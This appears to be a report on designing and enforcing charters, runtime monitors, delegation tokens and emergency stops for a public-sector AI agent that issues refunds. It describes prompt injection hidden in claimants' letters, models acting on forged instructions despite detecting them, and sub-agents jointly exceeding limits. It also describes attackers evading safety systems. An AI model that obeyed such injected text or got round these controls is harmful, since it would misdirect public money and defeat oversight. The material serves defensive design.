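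The most expensive gap in the draft is that the agent can keep its authority to issue refunds after the task is finished. At 10,000 a day, the agent could return the full 540,000 in 54 days. Its authority would then remain valid for another 36 days with nobody left to refund, and a fault in that period could cost up to 360,000. Bucci and colleagues call it "ghost execution" when an agent has a valid token and passes every check but its task is over. The revised charter allows one refund for each claimant on the list, and ends the power to issue refunds when the list is finished or on day 90, whichever comes first. The power to correct addresses can run for the full 90 days because addresses keep changing.

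Two permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. If some claimants get their refunds by cheque, a fraudster could persuade the agent to change a claimant's address and then wait for the cheque. The address change and the refund would each be within the agent's limits. The revised charter requires an officer's approval for any refund cheque within 30 days of an address change.

The draft allows sub-agents but lets them only read documents. This meets the important rule that no sub-agent gets more authority than the agent that started it. Bucci and colleagues warn against banning sub-agents completely, because software that can't pass on a small part of its authority may end up sharing its full credentials.

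The records clause needs more detail so that the log can show whether an action was authorized. Bucci and colleagues describe a case in which a system signed the permission and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The fix was a single signature covering both. In the revised charter, each log entry must give the charter's version, the ID of the agent or sub-agent, and the clause that permits the action, and a signature must bind all of these to the request.

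Better drafting can't enforce a charter. According to the threat model, "Agents do not pause to consult documentation, much less contracts and charters." Software has to apply the charter's limits each time the agent acts, but the charter can settle some difficult cases in advance. For example, the software should refuse an action if a network failure prevents it from confirming the agent's authority. An official might also revoke the charter while a refund is going out, so Bucci and Lu recommend deciding beforehand whether such actions may finish and how to record them. The invented agency lets a payment finish if the bank already has it, and holds the rest.

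Approvals are better kept for actions with larger consequences. Based on the threat model, requiring approval for everything may be less safe, because people who face constant requests may grant broad permission just to stop the interruptions. A charter can do even less about a stolen identity, since the thief gets whatever powers the agent has. The main way it can help is by keeping those powers small.

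The phrase "correct an address" is ambiguous. A claimant might write that she is staying with her sister for a month, and the agent might change her permanent address. The agent is authorized to do this, but neither she nor the agency wanted it. The revised charter defines a correction as a change to a permanent address that the claimant has confirmed. Someone could also cause a similar error deliberately by hiding instructions in a claimant's letter. The Government of Canada tells departments to treat such text as data to analyse and never as instructions to follow.

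Bucci and colleagues argue that a system should check whether the person behind a delegation can still direct or revoke it. The cases they distinguish range from a short absence to permanent incapacity. The first draft names the head of payments but doesn't say what happens if that person falls ill or changes jobs. The revised version borrows Canada's approach by naming a deputy and requiring the agent to be paused if neither person is available to take responsibility.

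### Is the signature a formality?

A busy official could sign even a well-drafted charter without reading it. An official responsible for 60 agents on 90-day charters would have to sign one every day and a half, including weekends. Digital NSW suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner. An owner with five agents would sign a charter every 18 days.

A signature does at least make someone responsible, which an agent's own "approval" does not do by default, as Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes. But a signature can't show whether the agency kept to the terms. For many clauses, an auditor can check this against the logs:

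- **Money and rate:** no refund exceeds 200, and no 24-hour period exceeds 10,000.
- **Forbidden actions:** no award falls or ends because of something the agent or a sub-agent did.
- **Data:** the agent opened only the types of record on its list.
- **Approvals:** each refund cheque sent soon after an address change has an officer's approval with an earlier time.
- **Expiry:** the agent issues no refunds after the list is finished, and takes no action at all after day 90.
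- **Change control:** the model version in each entry matches the one in the charter.
- **Required tests:** the log shows when each test took place and how long the agent kept acting after the order to stop.

The auditor needs the payment system's ledger as well as the agent's log, because a payment that bypassed the harness might never appear in the log. A refund in the ledger without a matching log entry would mean either that the log is incomplete or that someone has used the agent's access outside the harness.

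Dykstra also proposes "invalidation latency" as a measure for testing accountability. For a charter, this could be the time between a change that undermines the approval and the agent's suspension. If the developer installs a new model at ten o'clock and the agent keeps issuing refunds until four, the change-control clause has failed for six hours, even if the official read it carefully.

The logs can't show whether the legal basis is sound or whether the official understood the risk, but the history of renewals gives some indication of the official's care. If the head of payments signs every renewal within minutes, without asking a question or changing a limit, the signature has probably become a formality. Dykstra also wants organisations to show what they still don't know. The invented charter's signature page therefore lists what the tests did not cover, such as letters in languages the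 testers could not read, and the official has to accept each gap separately.

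## How are the charter's limits enforced and checked?

The software that enforces a charter's limits has to run outside the model, because an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore an instruction.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to apply the invented charter would be to copy its terms into the agent's prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt might include "never refund more than 200" and "never reduce an award", and the model would probably comply most of the time. But the model also reads claimants' letters as text, and someone could hide an instruction in a letter, an attack known as prompt injection. Nothing guarantees that the model will follow the agency's terms over the hidden instruction.

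*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that no defence placed in the prompt worked across all the models tested. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not act on a claim after detecting that it was forged. Others did, and in 25 of 509 logged executions the model called the claim forged and acted on it in the same response. How well a limit in a prompt holds therefore depends on the current model, which the developer may replace.

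The alternative is a reference monitor, ordinary software that every request must pass through and that applies fixed rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends moving enforcement from the model to such a monitor. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested one in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Agents made no forbidden calls to tools that changed records when the monitor was in place, compared with at least 33, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without it.

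The monitor had little effect on how many of these tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7% without it and 70.9% when it gave a reason for each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused without a reason, the rate fell to 68.9%, partly because agents kept retrying the same call. In a separate set of tests, the monitor cut the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. That figure overstates the monitor's benefit, because the agents in those tests had permission only to read, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues tested only fairly small models from one family, so their results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would attempt a forbidden call.

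### One refund, step by step

Suppose the fictional agency owes a claimant, Ms Hale, 150. The agent reads her file, and the model produces a request to issue a refund, including her claim number and the amount.

The platform that runs the agent first attaches the agent's registered identity to the request. The model can't fill in this field. Different agents have different limits, and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explains that an agent able to choose its own identity could escape its narrow rules and use the full authority of the account behind it. A hidden instruction in Ms Hale's letter therefore can't make the request appear to come from a manager.

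The harness then presents the agent's 15-minute token. The payment system checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether anyone has revoked it. If the head of payments withdrew the charter an hour ago, the system refuses the refund even though the agent is still running. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also distinguishes between ending an agent's authority and ending its operation, and notes that different organisations may hold the two powers.

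Next comes the policy check. The monitor gets its facts from the agency's own records, never from the model's account of them. Sankar and colleagues sort their rules into permits, requirements and prohibitions, and combine them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

The permit that applies to Ms Hale's refund covers refunds to claimants on the list. The requirements are that the amount is no more than 200 and no more than she is owed, that she has not already had a refund, and that the 24-hour total stays within 10,000. The prohibition on reducing an award doesn't apply. If no permit covers a request, the monitor refuses it by default.

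The last term in the formula deals with missing information. If the ledger is offline, a search for earlier refunds to Ms Hale finds none even if she has been paid, so the monitor treats the failed search as an error and refuses the refund.

Before the payment tool runs, the monitor reserves the 150 against the daily total. Suppose the agent has already paid out 9,800 and two requests for 150 arrive together. Either one alone would bring the total to 9,950, but both would bring it to 10,100, which is over the limit. Because the monitor has already reserved the first 150, the second request fails. The reservation also stays in place if the bank doesn't reply, so the agent can't pay Ms Hale twice by trying again.

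Rules like these need a record of earlier actions, which not every policy language keeps. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules, evaluates each request by itself. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) acknowledge in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that this makes rules about the order of actions hard to express. An agency using Cedar would have to keep the daily total elsewhere and supply it with each request.

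Finally, the log records the request, the facts used, the decision and the outcome. Sankar and colleagues reran their logs through the rules and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions. An auditor at the invented agency could do the same with Ms Hale's refund to check whether the monitor applied its rules correctly to the facts it had. But if the list overstated what she was owed, the rerun would approve the same wrong amount.

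### Tying the agent to an official

Ms Hale's refund depends on a token that connects the agent to the head of payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this connection with standards that much of the internet already uses. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, so that a calendar, for example, can read bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect builds on it by confirming who the person is.

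Under the proposal, which South and colleagues call authenticated delegation, the official logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation. Any service that trusts the provider can then check three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** identifies the official, as in an ordinary login.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
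- **The delegation token** refers to the other two and carries the official's signature. It can set out the agent's scope, when its authority expires, where to check for revocation and where to send logs.

A service that receives all three can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, who authorised the agent and for what. Without them, an agent often uses a copy of a person's login, and the service can't tell the agent from the person.

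The tokens prove that the head of payments signed, but not that the statute let her delegate the decision. The agency also needs to cancel the delegation when she leaves her post, because the tokens name her personally but the power belongs to her office.

The proposal separates limits on resources, such as which files and tools an agent can use, from limits on tasks. South and colleagues recommend enforcing the resource limits first, because ordinary software can list and check them. In the invented charter, "no health records" is a resource limit that software can easily enforce. "Return only money from the calculation error" is a task limit, which the agency can enforce only by turning it into something countable, in this case a list of claimants and amounts.

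The design lets the identity provider see which services the agent uses and when, which may be awkward if the provider is a private company. Some limits work only if the service the agent is using enforces them. South and colleagues do not settle how well their approach would work in practice, including how reliably a language model could translate an official's instructions into rules.

### Passing on less authority

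Under a rule called attenuation, no sub-agent gets more authority than the agent that started it. If *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions held at step *i* of a chain, then *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ. The invented charter lets sub-agents only read documents, so a malicious letter that takes over a sub-agent still can't trigger a payment.

*AIP* (2026) traces the idea to macaroons, tokens introduced in 2014 whose holder can add restrictions before passing them on. An OAuth token's holder can't do this and has to ask the server for a narrower token. But according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a client may also request and receive more authority than an earlier party in the chain held. The sources disagree about whether OAuth's token exchange records the chain. *AIP* says it doesn't, while *Bounded Agents* (2026) points to fields in the standard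 that list the successive parties. Such a record would help an auditor, but it wouldn't limit the authority passed along the chain.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which software treats a child token as malformed and rejects it if it would grant more authority than its parent. Before each use of a token, the software checks every link from the sub-agent back to the original grant, including whether anyone has revoked that link. Cancelling the refund agent's token would therefore also disable its sub-agents' tokens.

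These designs are still new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing an agent's authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who first granted it. An agency that wants this tracing to work across several suppliers would have to build part of it.

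Even perfect attenuation leaves two gaps. First, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out, it limits what a sub-agent can obtain for itself but not what its parent tells it. The refund agent could paste a claimant's address into the instructions for a sub-agent that has no access to addresses. Second, sub-agents can together exceed their parent's limit even if none does so alone. If the refund agent could start three sub-agents, each with its own limit of 10,000 a day, they could pay out 30,000 a day in total, so they have to share a single limit.

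### The delegation envelope

A token shows that the agent may issue refunds in general, but a particular refund can still be wrong for other reasons. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if four conditions all hold:

*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

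The semantic condition σ is that the action fits the task. The evidentiary condition ε is that current, admissible records support it. The procedural condition π is that the agent uses a permitted method, and the institutional condition ι is that it has the authority. The invented charter gives these answers for three requests:

| Condition | Refund of 150 | Refund of 250 | Cut to an award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
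| Semantic | Holds: it returns money from the calculation error | Holds if the money comes from the same error | Fails: the task is to return money |
| Evidentiary | Holds: the list shows 150 unpaid | Fails: no debt on the list exceeds 200 | Fails: the agent's records don't cover entitlement |
| Procedural | Holds: one payment through the refund tool | Fails: an officer has to decide first | Fails: the charter provides no procedure |
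| Institutional | Holds: within the limits | Fails: above 200 | Fails: the charter forbids it |
| Result | The agent pays | An officer reviews the case | The software refuses and alerts staff |

A person needs to look at the request for 250, partly because it should never arise. Either the list is wrong or something has misled the agent, and an officer who checked only the claimant's name before approving the request would not notice either problem.

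Some conditions are matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant's letter confirms a permanent move. For these, Armesto and Kolb offer a probabilistic version, in which the agent may act only if

Pr[ σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) ] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required probability, which stays the same or rises as severity increases. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency dropped its cap of 200 and set thresholds of 95% for a refund of 150 and 99% for one of 250. If the system estimated a 97% probability that all four conditions held in each case, it would pay the 150 and refer the 250 to an officer. It would still refuse to cut an award, because the charter forbids that outright. The probability that the institutional condition holds is then zero, which cannot meet any threshold.

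The probability has to cover all four conditions together. If each has a 98% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 92%, which is too low even for the smaller refund. If the estimates were accurate and all 6,000 refunds only just met a 95% threshold, about 300 would still break at least one condition. It makes sense for the agency to keep the fixed cap, check its records where they can settle a condition, and use probabilities only for the rest.

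Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a company that develops related systems, present a framework but report no experiment. They also warn that "authorised" means only that an action complies with the policy in force, and that the policy itself may be harmful.

### What the proofs and detection rates cover

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) applies several of these ideas to chains of agents in US federal systems. A central service issues every token and checks every delegation. In one example, a citizen applies for disability benefits, and an intake agent gives a second agent only its permission to read records. The second agent tries to send data to an outside address, and the service blocks the call because it isn't on the agent's list. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the service blocks because the agent may return only records, summaries and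 counts.

Fixed rules can enforce six properties of the design. Authority never widens along a chain, the original policy constraints stay in force, and auditors can trace any action back to the person who started the chain. The service can contain a violation by revoking the tokens that descend from it. Agents can make only listed calls and return only listed types of output.

Patil tested these six properties with a model checker, a program that works through every state an abstract description of a system can reach. The largest version had 2,744,789 states, and none violated any of the properties. This proves that the design, as described and at that size, never breaks its own rules, but not that the working prototype of about 350 lines of code matches the description. Patil says the guarantees depend on a correct implementation. They also fail if an attacker takes over the central service.

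Sankar and colleagues' proof is closer to the running software. They wrote their monitor in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history. The proof still relies on other software to report the facts correctly and to send every consequential request through the monitor.

Patil's seventh property, that each delegated task still serves the original purpose, has no such proof. Instead, a small language model checks whether the descriptions of the original and delegated tasks contradict each other. Before any further training, it detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After training on 190 examples from government work, it detected 88.3% (±8.5 percentage points) in Patil's test on examples held back from training.

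The trained model also raised false alarms on 12.3% of legitimate delegations. In a hypothetical agency with 10,000 delegations, ten of them malicious, staff would receive about nine true alarms and more than 1,200 false ones. Patil's full system avoids this by overriding an alarm when the description contains ordinary words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones, but an attacker can use ordinary words too. When Patil reworded malicious tasks more skilfully, detection was only 13%, although Patil doesn't say whether this was before or after the training.

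The complete system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 legitimate requests. But Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges that outside testers would provide stronger evidence. The lists of permitted calls and outputs stopped all 150 attacks even without the language model, which mainly helped by stopping some of them earlier. An agency with limited money would probably do better to spend it on keeping those lists short and accurate than on trying to detect bad intentions.

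### Whether the rule expresses what the official meant

Each of these proofs starts from a rule already written in formal terms. If a programmer wrote a rule that differs from what the head of payments meant, the software will enforce the programmer's version without error.

Translating a policy into enforceable checks by hand is slow. In an earlier study, researchers wrote 88 rules for an agent handling medical records but turned only 23 of them into checks. Mondl and colleagues used language models to translate the same policy into Cedar and covered more of it. When they replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, their rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with unrestricted tools had tried to change a record. It is hard to tell whether the agents kept breaking the policy or the rules were too strict, because the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether an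 agent could still do its job. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company that released the enforcement software, warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

Under the invented charter, an address correction requires a permanent address that the claimant has confirmed. A programmer can write a rule that checks the record for a "confirmed" entry. But something has to read the letter about a month at her sister's and decide whether to make that entry, and this is where meaning gets lost. The proof by Sankar and colleagues does not cover this step, which turns free conversation into a record of consent. In their experiments a language model did it, and some of its confirmations were wrong.

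Even the official's own words may be ambiguous. Patil lists tasks that could be innocent or harmful, such as "generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", which an agency might use to check its quality or to refuse more claims. The head of payments probably can't read formal rules fluently, but she can check how they apply to 20 or 30 worked cases before she signs. The cases should include some near the limits, such as a refund of exactly 200 or a temporary address.

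### Harm from permitted actions

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets a person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in the same workflow. They add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps, separation of duties and cumulative risk. The invented charter's rule about refund cheques after an address change is a condition of this kind.

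Someone has to identify each dangerous sequence of actions before the software can forbid it. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 400 possible sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. Most are harmless, but no official will review them all, and a new tool adds many more.

Repeated small errors can also do harm. If the agency's list overstated every debt by 20, and no corrected amount exceeded 200, all 6,000 refunds would pass every check and the agency would lose 120,000. The invented agency could compare a random sample of refunds with the original case files each week, which might reveal a wrong list before the agent finished paying from it. A monitor at the tool also can't judge the text an agent writes. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the reply itself succeeded 30.2% of the time with the monitor and 41.0% without it.

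## How do other dangerous systems build and prove a stop?

Software checks will miss some harm, so a public body also needs a stop that works. Other industries have much more experience with stopping dangerous systems. The US Congress required interstate trains to have continuous brakes in 1893, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law could provide for halting AI systems. In machines, chemical plants, railways, rockets and trading systems, a stop can fail even when the mechanism is sound, because people may not use it, it may do harm itself, or the halted system may restart. A mechanism that sits idle for years may also break without anyone noticing.

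### Three ways to stop a machine

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a red button on a yellow background. The international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), applies to most machines but exempts those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions. According to the manufacturer Leuze, the stop must also cover the whole machine unless that would cause a hazard.

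A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. Cutting the power immediately is often best, but a heavy blade may then keep spinning when a powered brake could stop it sooner.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for the invented benefits agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The agency cancels the agent's tokens immediately, even during a payment |
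| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The agent finishes the current payment, then loses its tokens |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses, but its tokens still work |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start again. Similarly, if a duty manager pauses the invented agent, it may still be able to make payments, so staff need to know which kind of stop each button triggers.

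### A button that nobody pressed

Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The problem was people's response, not the stop mechanism. The transit authority later ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one case can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

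Stopping an escalator needlessly can also be dangerous, because an abrupt halt can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear of pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Perez gives no example of an injury from a needless stop, so on this evidence not publicising the buttons was the worse mistake.

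For ordinary halts, engineers reduce the danger with a "glide stop", which slows the escalator gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). London's railway byelaws discourage misuse of the emergency stop with fines. A public body could give its staff a mild stop as well as a drastic one. In the invented agency, a duty manager who only suspects an error might hesitate to cancel all the agent's access but would probably hold the next hour's refunds.

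### Shutting down a chemical plant

Some systems can't safely stop all at once. A chemical reactor may hold material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power could stop the cooling while the reaction continues, which might cause an explosion or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore decide the order of a shutdown in advance, and operators train to follow it. Even when a US federal court halts a dangerous workplace, the law allows staff to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner."

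A plant has several layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, and if that doesn't work, an automatic shutdown takes over. If the pressure still rises, relief valves open, and physical containment limits what escapes. Engineers call the automatic shutdown a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a controller and shutdown valves, and brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a set limit.

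Designers usually try to ensure that a fault triggers a shutdown rather than blocks it. For example, compressed air can hold a fuel valve open against a spring. If the air supply or the control signal fails, the spring closes the valve. The 15-minute tokens in the invented charter work similarly, because the agent loses access if the service that renews them breaks down.

Some safe states are more complicated. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates major chemical sites, distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling. Active protection works only while its supplies of power and water last. A benefits agency has the same problem if its safe state requires staff to take over cases, because they need working computers and access to the files.

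Several layers also offer much less protection if one fault can disable them all. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 emergencies. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10,000. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. HSE's measures for avoiding this include separate cables and power supplies, and sometimes equipment from different manufacturers. It also counts shared maintenance staff and procedures as a possible common weakness. A public body would have such a weakness if its agent, monitoring and stop button all ran under the same cloud account.

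HSE also distinguishes the system that runs a plant from the systems that protect it. Its risk assessments treat a failure of the ordinary control system as a possible cause of an accident, so a company can't count that system as protection. By the same reasoning, a public body should not count a model's good behaviour as a layer of protection. Choosing a well-behaved model should still mean that the body needs the stop less often.

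People are often the least reliable layer. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action in one emergency out of ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might improve the figure to one in 100. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms sounded before a release of toxic gas killed four workers. According to Perez, staff in the control room had blamed the high pressure on a long-standing problem. HSE recommends that each safety alarm have a simple written response that never varies.

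The person who sees the danger may also have no power to act on it. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. In the invented agency, the first person to notice wrong refunds might be a call-centre worker, who would need a quick way to reach one of the three stop-holders.

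### An attack on the safety system

The controllers that shut down a plant run software, so attackers can target them. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how hackers in 2017 moved through the office and industrial networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to reach its safety system. There they installed malware, now known as Triton, which gave them control of the safety controllers.

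The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. Prosecutors have not proved this in court.

Bugs in the malware exposed the attack. According to the FBI, several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The indictment lists two such shutdowns. Investigators then found the malware while looking for the cause. The fail-safe design worked against a fault nobody had planned for, but it might not have worked against malware without those bugs.

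The FBI advises companies to put safety systems on isolated networks and keep the controllers in locked cabinets. Some controllers have a physical key switch with a "program" position, and the FBI recommends an alarm whenever the key is in that position. A public body could similarly alert a second person whenever someone changes the settings of an agent's stop.

After the August attack, the hackers also went back to a file server to learn how the plant had responded. A public body should therefore protect the plans and results of its shutdown tests, because they could show an attacker how to get around the stop.

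### Stopping one train among many

Halting one system can endanger others that are still running. If a train breaks down between stations, the next train may run into it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a halted train to walk back along the track and lay detonators, small charges that explode under a wheel to warn an approaching driver. He had to place them a quarter of a mile, half a mile and at least three-quarters of a mile behind the train.

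A train driver who set off a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal. Later, crews could clip a wire across the rails to make the signalling system register the track as occupied and turn the signals behind the train to danger. The invented agency's software should also treat a missing signal as a reason to stop, and refuse a refund when it can't confirm the agent's authority.

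Passengers can raise an alarm too, but on current trains it doesn't apply the brakes between stations. The driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can leave safely. This makes sense in a tunnel, but passengers need to know somebody has heard them. In two London incidents, the alarms worked but nobody told the passengers. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common station in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers left a train in a similar way.

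HSE expects a plant's protective system to show both that it has received a demand and that it has carried out the necessary actions. A stop button for an agent should give staff the same two confirmations, because an agent that has received a stop request may still be making payments.

A system can also stop and then start moving again. On 5 July 2013, a crew parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Following railway instructions, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

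The firefighters followed their instructions, but the instructions didn't cover a train that needed its engine running to stay still. A paused agent could be in a similar position if a scheduled job, or a colleague who doesn't know why it was paused, can restart it. HSE advises that automatic shutdowns in plants should not reset themselves without adequate justification. The invented charter could require a stop-holder to approve any restart.

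### How often does a stop fail?

A shutdown valve may stay open for years and slowly rust in place. Nobody would notice in normal operation, because the valve doesn't need to close. A proof test is a periodic check for such hidden faults so that staff can repair them.

Engineers estimate how much these tests help with a short formula. Let λ be the yearly rate of dangerous faults that nothing else reveals, and *T* the number of years between tests. If λ is constant, the probability that such a fault is present at time *t* after a test is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). For small values this is close to λ*t*, so it rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. The average is half of that:

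PFDavg ≈ λ*T* / 2

PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the stop won't work when someone needs it. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) explains the division by two with the assumption that a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose a stop develops one hidden fault every 100 years on average, so that λ is 0.01 a year. With annual tests, the average probability of failure is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. With a test every five years, it is 0.025, or 1 in 40.

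The process industry groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels, or SILs. A function at SIL 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Testing this stop every year would put it in the SIL 2 range, while testing it every five years would put it in SIL 1. A full SIL claim also depends on how the system is designed and managed.

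This calculation assumes that a test finds every fault, but real tests often don't. If a test finds only a share *c* of the faults, and the rest persist until a complete overhaul after *L* years, the formula given in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* becomes:

PFDavg ≈ *c*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L* / 2

With annual tests that find 70% of faults and an overhaul every ten years, the first part is 0.0035 and the second is 0.015. The total is 0.0185, nearly four times the total with complete tests. The table below uses the same fault rate and, for incomplete tests, the same ten years between overhauls.

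| Test | Average probability of failure | Roughly | SIL range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year, finds all faults | 0.005 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| Every five years, finds all faults | 0.025 | 1 in 40 | 1 |
| Every year, finds 70% | 0.0185 | 1 in 54 | 1 |
| Every month, finds 70% | 0.0153 | 1 in 65 | 1 |
| Every year, finds 95% | 0.00725 | 1 in 138 | 2 |

Testing every month instead of every year makes little difference when the test misses 30% of faults, because most of the risk comes from faults it can't find. Improving the annual test so that it finds 95% of faults helps much more.

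Tests miss faults for practical reasons. Some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, can't survive a test, according to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*. Engineers can't test other parts while the plant is running, or without endangering workers. A common partial test moves a valve by only 10–20% of its travel, which shows that the valve isn't stuck but doesn't show that it closes tightly. HSE therefore also wants end-to-end tests, from the sensor to the final valve. For an agent that issues refunds, checking that the stop button sends its signal would be a partial test. An end-to-end test would also check that refunds stop leaving the bank.

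Green and Bell advise testing equipment as found, before anyone cleans or repairs it, because otherwise nobody learns whether it would have worked the day before. A test can also introduce a fault, such as when technicians disconnect a sensor and forget to reconnect it, so HSE wants written steps for reconnecting sensors and checking them. An agency that switched off its monitoring during a drill would likewise need written steps for restoring and checking it.

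These figures cover only the equipment. If someone has to notice the problem and press the button, human error matters much more than equipment failure. HSE's typical figure is one human failure in ten. Even with complete annual tests, the person and the mechanism together would fail in about 10.5% of emergencies. A perfect mechanism would reduce this only to 10%. A public body may therefore gain more from an automatic trigger or better training than from a more reliable button.

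Testing can also be expensive. Green and Bell give an example of a test that costs about £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production. The invented agency would lose little by stopping its refunds for an hour, so it has less reason to limit testing. As a rule of thumb, HSE suggests testing at intervals about a tenth as long as the time between faults and the time between emergencies. If the agency expected to need the stop once every two years, it would on that basis test about every ten weeks, slightly more often than the 90-day charter requires.

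### Destroying a rocket

The safe state for a rocket that has gone off course may be destruction, because an explosion over empty sea does less harm than a crash into a town. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks up the vehicle. An officer on the ground can trigger the system, or an onboard computer can do so when the rocket crosses a preset limit. The system typically has its own batteries and receivers, so a fault in the rocket's main electronics shouldn't disable it.

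US Federal Aviation Administration rules require the system for stopping a rocket in flight to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for launches where a failure could do the most harm. Proving this by repeated trials alone would take 2,995 consecutive successes, because a system that works 99.9% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing that many. Destroying 2,995 rockets in tests is impractical, so engineers rely on design analysis and component testing.

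By the same arithmetic, a few successful drills prove little about an agent. A stop would have to work 29 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in ten attempts, and 299 times in a row to show that it fails less than once in 100. Five successful annual drills would still be consistent with a stop that fails more than 40% of the time.

### Halting a trading algorithm

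Trading systems resemble AI agents more than valves and rockets do, because they send instructions through software and can repeat a mistake very quickly. On 1 August 2012, a malfunction at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of erroneous orders to stock markets in about 45 minutes. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* puts the loss at $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

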